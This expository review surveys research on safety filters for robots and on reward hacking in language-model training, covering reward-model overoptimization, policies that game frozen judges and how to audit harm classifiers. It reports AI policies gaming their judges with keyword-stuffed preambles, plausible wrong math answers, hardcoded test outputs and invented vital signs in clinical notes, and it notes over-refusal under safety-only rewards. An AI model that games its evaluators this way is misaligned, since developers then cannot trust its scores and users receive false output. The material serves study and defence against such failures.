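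Guo and colleagues' full method, DRCORL, learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They compared it with CPQ, an older method that assigns high costs to actions missing from the records. In the table, a return of 0 matches the worst recorded episode and a return of 1 matches the best. A cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Simulated robot | CPQ return | CPQ cost | DRCORL return | DRCORL cost |
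|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71 | 14.7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

CPQ kept the ant within its limit but got less reward than the worst episode in the data. It was designed to be just as pessimistic with the half-cheetah, yet it exceeded the limit almost fifteenfold. Pessimism can evidently reduce reward a great deal without making the robot safe. The table does not isolate the effect of the upper bound, because DRCORL also trains the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour and combines the reward and cost updates differently.

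C-MCTS also uses an ensemble, but treats disagreement in almost the opposite way. If its critics disagree by more than a set threshold, the planner ignores their warning and keeps the action. With a strict threshold of 0.1, the planner ignored most of the warnings and the rover exceeded its cost limit, but the rover stayed within the limit when the threshold was 0.5.

Zhang and Guo worry more about overestimates. They add a penalty that pulls the critic's estimates toward zero and cap each estimate at the cost limit. Choosing the minimum already biases estimates downward, so the penalty and cap make sense only if the critic would otherwise overestimate costs. That depends on the task and the data, so developers have to compare the estimates with actual costs, as Gao and colleagues did.

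### When a classifier supplies the danger signal

No ordinary sensor can detect that sweets have spilled from a bag. To prevent such spills, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, hand-labelled camera images of visible failures and trained a model to recognise them. Their robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles, and the safety system took over when a person steering the arm tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end.

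The system needs a forecast as well as a classifier, and gets it from a world model. This is a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state for any proposed action. The classifier gives each latent state z a score l(z), which is negative for failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the recursion for the long-term value:

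V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

V is the worst score the robot will get if it does everything it can to stay safe. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. V differs from Q_C, which adds up the costs expected under the current policy. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state after each proposed action. If V is too low in that state, a fallback policy trained to keep V high takes control.

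The maximum in this recursion causes the same problem as the minimum did before. The fallback policy looks for the actions with the highest estimated safety, and those include actions whose safety the world model overestimates. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contained no images of the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the world model had to predict such a drive, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place. A classifier that was right about every real image could still classify this drive as safe, because the predicted images showed no failure.

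Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty score u. The classifier's score becomes

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

so any prediction with u above the threshold ε counts as a failure, however safe it looks. The constant κ only sets the scale. Seo and colleagues choose ε from held-out recordings so that most familiar steps fall below it. This limits false alarms on familiar data and gives no guarantee about misses.

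The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a driving simulation whose training data contained only safe runs, the filter caught 95 per cent of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the detection rate to 43 per cent. Lowering it by 0.3 increased false alarms to 15 per cent and hardly improved detection.

Seo and colleagues then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is the earlier filter, which lacks the uncertainty score. COMBO trains the value pessimistically but does not measure uncertainty.

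| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe, counting all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, counting only missing knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

COMBO overrode more than half of the actions without reducing the number of failures. One of the two versions of UNISafe also counts ordinary randomness in how the blocks move as uncertainty, although more data would not remove it. That version had slightly fewer failures than the other, but the arm never finished in 28 per cent of trials. The better version, which does not count this randomness, had a failure rate 10 percentage points lower than LatentSafe's, but its success rate was only 4 points higher and its timeout rate rose by 7 points.

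Seo and colleagues ran a hardware test in which a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. They trained the models on 720 recordings, of which 480 showed successes, 90 showed collapses and 150 showed random movement without contact. The recordings left out most of the ways a tower can fall. A person then steered the arm by remote control. UNISafe let the person tilt and ease out blocks freely, but intervened when the movements became erratic or unfamiliar. LatentSafe rated some unfamiliar movements as safe, and the tower fell.

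Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 sequences of movements that had previously brought the tower down. Fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. A replayed sequence doesn't adapt to the filter, so this test measures how well the filter detects known bad behaviour. A policy trained to complete the task despite the filter might find movements that are dangerous but familiar enough to pass. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs the scene. It can also fail in familiar scenes, where the world model's predictions may agree closely but be wrong.

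Some errors arise earlier, when the world model compresses the image. Suppose two bottles look identical but only one has a loose cap. If the latent state is the same for both, no classifier or critic that uses it can tell them apart. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the filter can then classify an unsafe physical state as safe. Stricter thresholds produce the opposite error. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter calibrated to accept very few failures must refuse the safe state too. The robot would leave both bottles on the table, and only a better camera or a more detailed latent state would let it pick up the closed one.

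## How far a policy's score departs from the truth under a frozen judge

Chatbot developers have no simulator that records harm, and they often freeze the judge while the policy changes. To measure how far the judge's score departs from the truth, researchers need a stand-in for it. The first large study used a bigger model, and a later one used math problems with known answers.

### A gold model in place of people

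In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one reward model's scores as the truth, because human graders would have been far too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of its choices. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

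The researchers used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks one of n responses and the policy stays the same. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting policy by the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty charges for, and called its square root d. The gain in true reward, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

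Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the reinforcement learning curve gives a true reward of 3.0 at d = 5 and a peak of 5.0 at about d = 20. The reward falls to 3.1 by d = 40 and to zero at about 55, where the policy is no better than before training. The small model's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. A developer who saw only that score would prefer the policy at 40 to the one at 5, although they are about equally good, and would prefer the one at 55 to both. Whatever the constants, the true reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

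With the same constants, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. The distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The logarithm in the other curve is probably just a convenient description. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and a quadratic in d fit about as well.

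One example behind the averages in the 2022 experiments is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidate answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, while the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the small model's top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was a muddled one about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model was also an imperfect judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may make correlated errors. If the gold model shared some of the small models' errors, the experiment understates how far their scores departed from human opinion.

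### What moves the peak

Larger judges helped. In reinforcement learning, β shrank as the reward model grew, while α stayed nearly the same. A small change in β has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and raises the true reward at the peak from 5.0 to 10.9.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons brought no improvement, whereas four times as many new ones did. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later looked for the exact relationship, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

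√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 per cent. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, because once K exceeds roughly log M, further training mostly risks over-optimization. The evidence comes from selecting and reweighting responses that a fixed model had already written, so it has yet to be confirmed with a policy in training.

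In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the popular KL penalty had the same effect as ending training sooner. Changing its weight did not change the true reward a policy earned after moving a given distance from its starting point. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it agrees with the results for the drawer-opening robots, where a stronger penalty only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures.

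Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to two causes. The first is noise. Suppose the judge's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of judge score then brings, on average, this much true reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the noise in the judge's score has the same variance as the true reward, half of every gain in the score is real. This noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make the true reward fall. The fall has been attributed to drift, as when a judge that correctly learned to prefer longer answers keeps rewarding length far beyond anything in its training data.

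Retraining the judge on fresh outputs should help only with the second cause. If developers use k judges in turn, each over an equal share of the distance, and the constants stay the same, the formula predicts an extra true reward of βd log k. In the example, using four judges instead of one would raise the true reward at d = 20 from 5 to 12. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it must fail at some point because it predicts unlimited gains from ever more frequent retraining.

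### Why a low test error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) examines whether a low enough average error in the judge guarantees a good policy. It measures failure by regret, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable. It defines a set of training data as safe if optimizing any reward model with an average error below ε on those data yields a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

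The paper gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as another language or a text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the judge's errors range from 0 to 1 and the developers require an average error below 0.001. If fewer than one training response in 1,000 uses the emoji style, the judge can give every harmful answer in that style the top score and still meet the requirement. The policy can then learn to write bomb instructions in that style.

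Adding emoji examples is not enough if there are more than 1,000 such styles, because at least one style must then make up less than a thousandth of the data. In that case, no training set is safe in the paper's sense. A KL penalty does not restore the guarantee if the starting policy gives some harmful answer a low enough probability, and language models give nearly every possible answer a tiny probability.

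A guarantee exists if the training data gives every possible action some probability and the average error is small enough for the rarest action. For a chatbot, that error would have to be infeasibly small. But the definition of a safe dataset is very strict, since one bad reward model makes a dataset unsafe even if no real training run would ever produce that model. The researchers expect neural networks to do better than this worst case.

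Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a limit that depends on how hard the developers optimize:

loss ≤ ½ × pressure × coverage × error

The loss is how far the trained policy falls short of the ideal policy, the one that training on the true reward would have produced, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. Pressure is 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty, and error is the variance of the judge's mistakes on the test data. Coverage is the largest factor by which the trained policy, or any policy between it and the ideal one, makes a response more common than it was in the test data. With light optimization, coverage stays near 1, and a low test error is reassuring. If training makes some response 1,000 times as common, the loss can be 1,000 times as large for the same test error.

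This is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller, because wrong scores below the policy's average generally do no harm, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows. But *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learning method, some true reward forces a loss of the order of √(coverage × error).

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested how a rare error grows under optimization. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and it gave the user's wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. Optimizing against a judge that the researchers had deliberately instructed to reward agreement with the user raised this rate to 37.7 per cent. When they corrected the judge on 256 answers sampled from the original model, the error rate after optimization was still above 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of those answers were right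 and did not expose the judge's flaw. When they instead sampled answers that an optimized policy might come to favour, the same number of corrections brought the rate down to 2.1 per cent. They calculated the optimized probabilities exactly, without a training run.

Their other experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctors' conversations with patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded vital signs even when the model had made them up. When the judge's instructions were revised using eight typical notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent. With a revision based on eight notes sampled by the new method, the share fell to 1.0 per cent. Another language model, not a physician, checked these notes.

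### Choosing a judge by its accuracy

Developers commonly choose the judge that does best on a fixed test set. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this judge can train a worse policy than one that scores lower. They trained language models to compare short stories, used these judges to train story-writing policies, and rated the policies with a larger reference judge. One judge agreed with the reference on 79.2 per cent of test pairs partway through its training and on 82.3 per cent later, but the earlier version trained the policy that the reference rated higher.

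Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the test set than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak reference score in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The reference was also a verdict-only judge, and may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. A second outside model preferred the verdict-only policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

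Larger judges helped here as well, even when they were larger than the policy. The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps, while the two smallest were still near their best at around 460. Steps and KL divergence measure different things, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

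A test score can also mislead when developers have tuned the judge on the test examples. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions and keeping the versions that a judge scores higher. One judge rated code quality on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, it gave the same rating as human engineers 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9 per cent. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge agreed on only about 41 per cent of the others. However, engineers had rated only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated to their ratings had supplied the rest, so its errors may explain some of the gap.

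In one of Wahi's legal suites, a different judge checked whether an agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer added a preamble full of keywords that the judge rewarded, and the pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no better at finding defects. This happened without any change to a model's weights, so a search over written instructions is enough to exploit a judge.

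### Wrong answers to school mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, could compare judges directly with the truth because the policies solved grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a public collection. Wang first trained two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions, then trained them with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward was a frozen judge's probability that a solution was correct. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the reference answer.

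When the smaller policy was trained under a judge with 3 billion parameters, the share of its answers to 200 new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. In the 2022 curves, by contrast, the true reward rises at first. Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of Wang's 12 pairings of judge and policy.

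The wrong answers that the judge accepted were fluent, ordinary solutions. One correctly works out that Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then gives the total as 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such answers that Wang examined, 127 had a wrong plan and 54 had an arithmetic error.

To compare judges, Wang subtracted their starting errors. If a judge accepts a share m₀ of wrong answers before training and m later, the depth of exploitation is (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀), which is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives the results for the smaller policy. Discrimination is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

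| Judge | Discrimination | Misses before | Misses, steps 101–150 | Depth | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
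| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

Policies generally exploited judges with better discrimination less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between discrimination and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The real uncertainty is greater, because several pairings share a judge or a policy. Across model families, size alone was a poor predictor of depth, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths from 0.37 to 0.85. Even the best judge ended up accepting nearly half of all wrong answers.

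Wang also repeated the training with the true answer as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The weaker judges probably did cause its large losses, because it had no such losses with the true reward.

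Accuracy measured during training would have misled a developer, even one who had the correct answers. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training samples rose from 24 to 39 per cent. Training samples include random variation, and most of the rise came from the policy becoming more consistent. Wang found that after 50 steps, accuracy had risen by 13 points on random samples but by less than half a point on the policy's single most likely answers.

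Wang set out to learn whether the judge's own ability or its advantage over the policy matters more. Two comparisons, chosen in advance, counted against the explanation based on advantage. In one, the judge with the larger advantage became half exploited 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the explanations statistically, partly because the measure of advantage is calculated from the judge's discrimination. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It came from a different model family and solved about as many problems as the policy, and both it and the judge chosen for comparison ended up almost completely exploited. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policies they train.

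### From correctness to safety

The theoretical limits apply to any true reward, including one that measures harm. They may be more worrying for safety, because the most dangerous outputs are often rare in the data used to build and test a judge. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over to safety classifiers.

A small policy that can't solve a mathematics problem earns a high reward only if it writes a convincing wrong answer. A chatbot can refuse instead, as Qwen3-4B nearly always did when its reward measured only safety. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found a similar shift towards refusal with factual questions. As the researchers made one judge stricter, the model trained against it refused more often, and its share of wrong answers fell from 31 per cent to 2 per cent. A safety judge may therefore produce over-refusal before hidden harm. Once developers also reward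 helpfulness, refusing lowers the policy's reward, and a harmful answer that the judge misses may again earn the most.

A preference score can also keep rising indefinitely, while the reward from a yes-or-no harm label stops rising once a response counts as safe. If all eight responses in a GRPO group receive the same reward, the group does not change the policy. If the reward is instead the judge's probability of harm, responses that all count as safe can still receive different rewards and change the policy. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a difference between 0.5 and 1 per cent can change the policy as much as one between 10 and 90 per cent.

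Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Developers now train far more capable policies.

Safety research also has no answer key, and a reference judge helps only if its errors differ from the training judge's. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, when one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the other judges also rejected it 61 to 88 per cent of the time. When the judge accepted a correct answer, most of the others rejected it 16 to 36 per cent of the time. Harm classifiers may overlap to a similar degree in the harmful outputs they miss.

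## Which of a judge's errors a policy exploits first

Judges of mathematical answers sometimes accept text that no person would, such as gibberish or a bare claim to be correct. Developers can look for these flaws by giving a judge bad answers before training, but that test does not show which flaws a policy will exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge that accepted many bad answers, yet the policy never exploited it. Further training on grading made the judge more accurate, but the policy exploited the new version after about 450 steps.

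Lyu and colleagues explain such results with a simple count. A flaw affects training only if the policy produces a bad answer of that kind and the judge accepts it. For each pattern of bad answer they calculate

exposure = responses per step × propensity × acceptance rate

Propensity is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern, and the acceptance rate is the share of those that the judge passes. Multiplying both by the number of responses per training step gives exposure, the average number of rewards the pattern earns per step. Suppose each step has 256 responses. A pattern that makes up 2 per cent of them and passes 61 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that makes up 1 per cent and passes 90 per cent of the time earns about 2.3. The policy is likely to exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the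 rarer one.

### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested this idea with 14 patterns of degenerate or self-asserting answers that contain no real mathematics. The policy was a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges compared its answers with the correct ones. On its own, the policy produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step.

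The researchers therefore taught the policy to produce these patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with bad ones. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one version, 1.2 per cent for another and 4.0 per cent for the third. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a given judge accepted it.

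Before reinforcement learning, the researchers measured propensities on thousands of sampled responses and acceptance rates on 471 problems. They then trained the policy with GRPO in 36 main runs of 300 steps, using seven judges. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty.

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest acceptance rate would have predicted the first exploit in only 6 of those runs, and choosing the one with the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 of the 12, the pattern exploited first ranked highest on neither factor.

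These 12 tests are not independent, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. They also don't show that the two factors deserve equal weight, because a formula that gave propensity anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of the acceptance rate would have picked the same 12 patterns. Acceptance rates alone also did fairly well at the broader task of separating patterns that the policy would exploit at some point from those it never would. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher acceptance rate than an unexploited one 94 per cent of the time, and a higher exposure 97 per cent of the time.

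In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that started with fewer than 1.92 rewards per step. Above that level, doubling the starting rewards per step roughly halved the time to exploitation. On the fitted curve, exploitation starts at about step 90 for a pattern that begins with 3 rewards per step and about step 45 for one that begins with 6. Every run used 256 responses per step, so it is unclear whether larger runs would need the same number of rewards or the same share of responses.

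In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give separate evidence that propensity matters. They altered an exact arithmetic checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. One base model learned to exploit this and ended with 0.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent under the exact checker. An instruction-tuned model never wrote the keyword during training and learned normally from the same faulty checker. When the checker instead accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the base model still reached 82.2 per cent.

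### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when developers patch a flaw. They repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. They chose runs where, with that pattern blocked, exposure and acceptance rate predicted that the policy would exploit different patterns first. Of the predictions recorded before training, those based on exposure were right in three of the four runs, and those based on acceptance rate were right in none.

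In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still began with the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Patching a single flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly.

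In the main runs, bad answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary training data would contain. Six more runs used only two patterns each, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern exploited first | Other pattern | Predicted step (90% range) | Actual step |
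|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13% of responses, 61% accepted, exposure 3.33 | 0.59% of responses, 90% accepted, exposure 1.35 | 44–153 | 60 |
| 2 | 2.46% of responses, 69% accepted, exposure 4.33 | 0.66% of responses, 86% accepted, exposure 1.46 | 33–117 | 40 |
| 3 | 1.40% of responses, 90% accepted, exposure 3.23 | 1.87% of responses, 30% accepted, exposure 1.43 | 45–158 | 60 |

Exposure gave the right prediction in all six runs. Acceptance rate alone would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and propensity alone for the third. But the higher exposure in each pair was more than twice the lower, so the method might do less well when exposures are closer, such as 3.1 and 2.3. The researchers also dropped another pair before training because they could not reliably establish from their measurements that exposure and propensity predicted different patterns.

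### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The researchers had classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. The seeded policies exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. They did so in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even when a pattern had an exposure of 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7 per cent of the bad answers in both groups, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

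The difference comes from the way GRPO scores each response against its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response then has a group-adjusted score, or advantage, of

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted response has an advantage of about 2.5 when the judge accepts one response in eight, and 0.5 when it accepts six. On a hard problem, a degenerate answer may be the only one rewarded, so the update pushes the policy strongly toward it. On an easy problem, several correct solutions receive the same reward, so the push toward a degenerate answer is weaker. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted bad answer therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage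 on hard problems as on easy ones.

A pattern also loses ground each time the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate a, its average advantage is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

With a at 61 per cent, this is about 1.0 when q is 21 per cent and slightly negative when q is 64 per cent. The same pattern can therefore spread on hard problems and shrink on easy ones. This also helps explain the one wrong prediction in the patching test. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, but it accepted 26 per cent of all responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

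An accepted bad answer gets a larger advantage on hard problems than on easy ones, mostly because GRPO subtracts the group average. Lyu and colleagues calculate that the advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems under Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that prompts solved 5 or 95 per cent of the time count more than twice as much as prompts solved half the time.

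The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the result. But Wong and colleagues found a similar effect in programming, where unmonitored policies cheated in every run on hard problems and in 60 per cent of runs on easier ones.

### When another pattern takes over

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy also began to exploit the other pattern, 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, even though that pattern's exposure had started at only 0.89 to 1.46. By step 300, the second pattern had replaced the first in all three runs.

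In every such case, the judge accepted the later pattern more often. At the start of a run on hard problems, q is low, so any pattern with a fairly high acceptance rate can grow. Once one pattern fills most of each group, q approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then gain on it only if the judge accepts that other pattern more often and the policy still produces it. In one run with the first pair, the policy stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often before that pattern could take over. A judge's weakest spot may therefore matter more later in training than at the start.

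### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both the original judge and the more accurate one. On hard problems, the policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the original judge in only one. That was also the only run where a pattern's exposure to the original judge exceeded 1.92.

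The extra training raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent, but it also raised the judge's acceptance rate for two of the degenerate patterns, from 13 to 63 per cent for one and from 37 to 61 per cent for the other. The accuracy test used 1,000 of the policy's own responses, which probably included few such answers. In the grade-school mathematics experiments, policies generally exploited more accurate judges less deeply, but those policies wrote ordinary wrong solutions, the kind of answer the researchers had used to measure accuracy.

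One of the seven judges accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no policy exploited it. This judge gives its verdict without writing reasoning first. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger judge of the same type, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of those given by GPT-4o, their reference judge. They suggest that a bad answer can steer the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, so a judge that writes none is harder to mislead.

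### What exposure leaves out

Some exploits spread more easily than others with the same exposure. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies on programming problems where passing a few visible tests earned the full reward. At first, many of the wrong programs that passed were incorrect attempts at a solution, and far fewer just listed the expected outputs, but listing the outputs eventually dominated. A likely reason is that listing outputs works on any problem with visible tests, while a bug that happens to pass the tests works on only one problem.

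Deng and colleagues also found that prompt order, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt all affected when cheating took hold, even with the same starting policy. The timing curve from Lyu and colleagues may therefore apply only to their training settings.

A policy can also exploit a judge's error sooner when the feature the judge wrongly rewards is common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested four artificial biases in a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained a policy against each bias on two sets of tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the favoured feature was more common in successful answers than in failed ones. It never exploited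 the bias in the other two runs, probably because it rarely produced the favoured feature on those tasks.

### Auditing a harm classifier

Applying exposure to a harm classifier is an extrapolation. Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the policy exploited its judges only after the researchers had taught it the bad answers. Newer judges may also be harder to fool in this way. The researchers audited Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, and it accepted each pattern at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

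An audit of a harm classifier would have to start by listing ways a response can be harmful, grouped by features that a policy could learn to repeat, such as a language or a fictional setting. Developers would then measure how often the policy writes each kind of response to the training prompts. They would need to use the exact model they plan to train, because safety training changes these rates. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned harmful exploitation in a setting where safety-trained models of the same size showed little or none.

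Developers would also have to measure how often the classifier passes each kind of harmful response, using labels that do not come from the classifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot tell from the training record whether the accepted responses are right, even if it includes every response, verdict and gradient. People would probably have to supply at least some of the labels, since Lee and colleagues found that using reference judges greatly inflated the count of confident misses.

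The audit then has to compare the pass rate with the reward for other responses to the same prompts. Suppose a classifier passes 95 per cent of all responses and 90 per cent of harmful ones written as fiction. If safety is the only reward, the fictional responses earn less than average and should become rarer, even though most of them pass. If the reward also includes helpfulness, they could still earn more than average, so the audit would have to compare total rewards.

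The patterns a policy exploits later in training can differ from those it exploits first, so one audit before training would not be enough. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges, Gupta and Joshi (2026) recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Developers would also need a large sample to find rare kinds of harm, because a pattern absent from 4,000 responses could still make up nearly 0.1 per cent of the policy's output.

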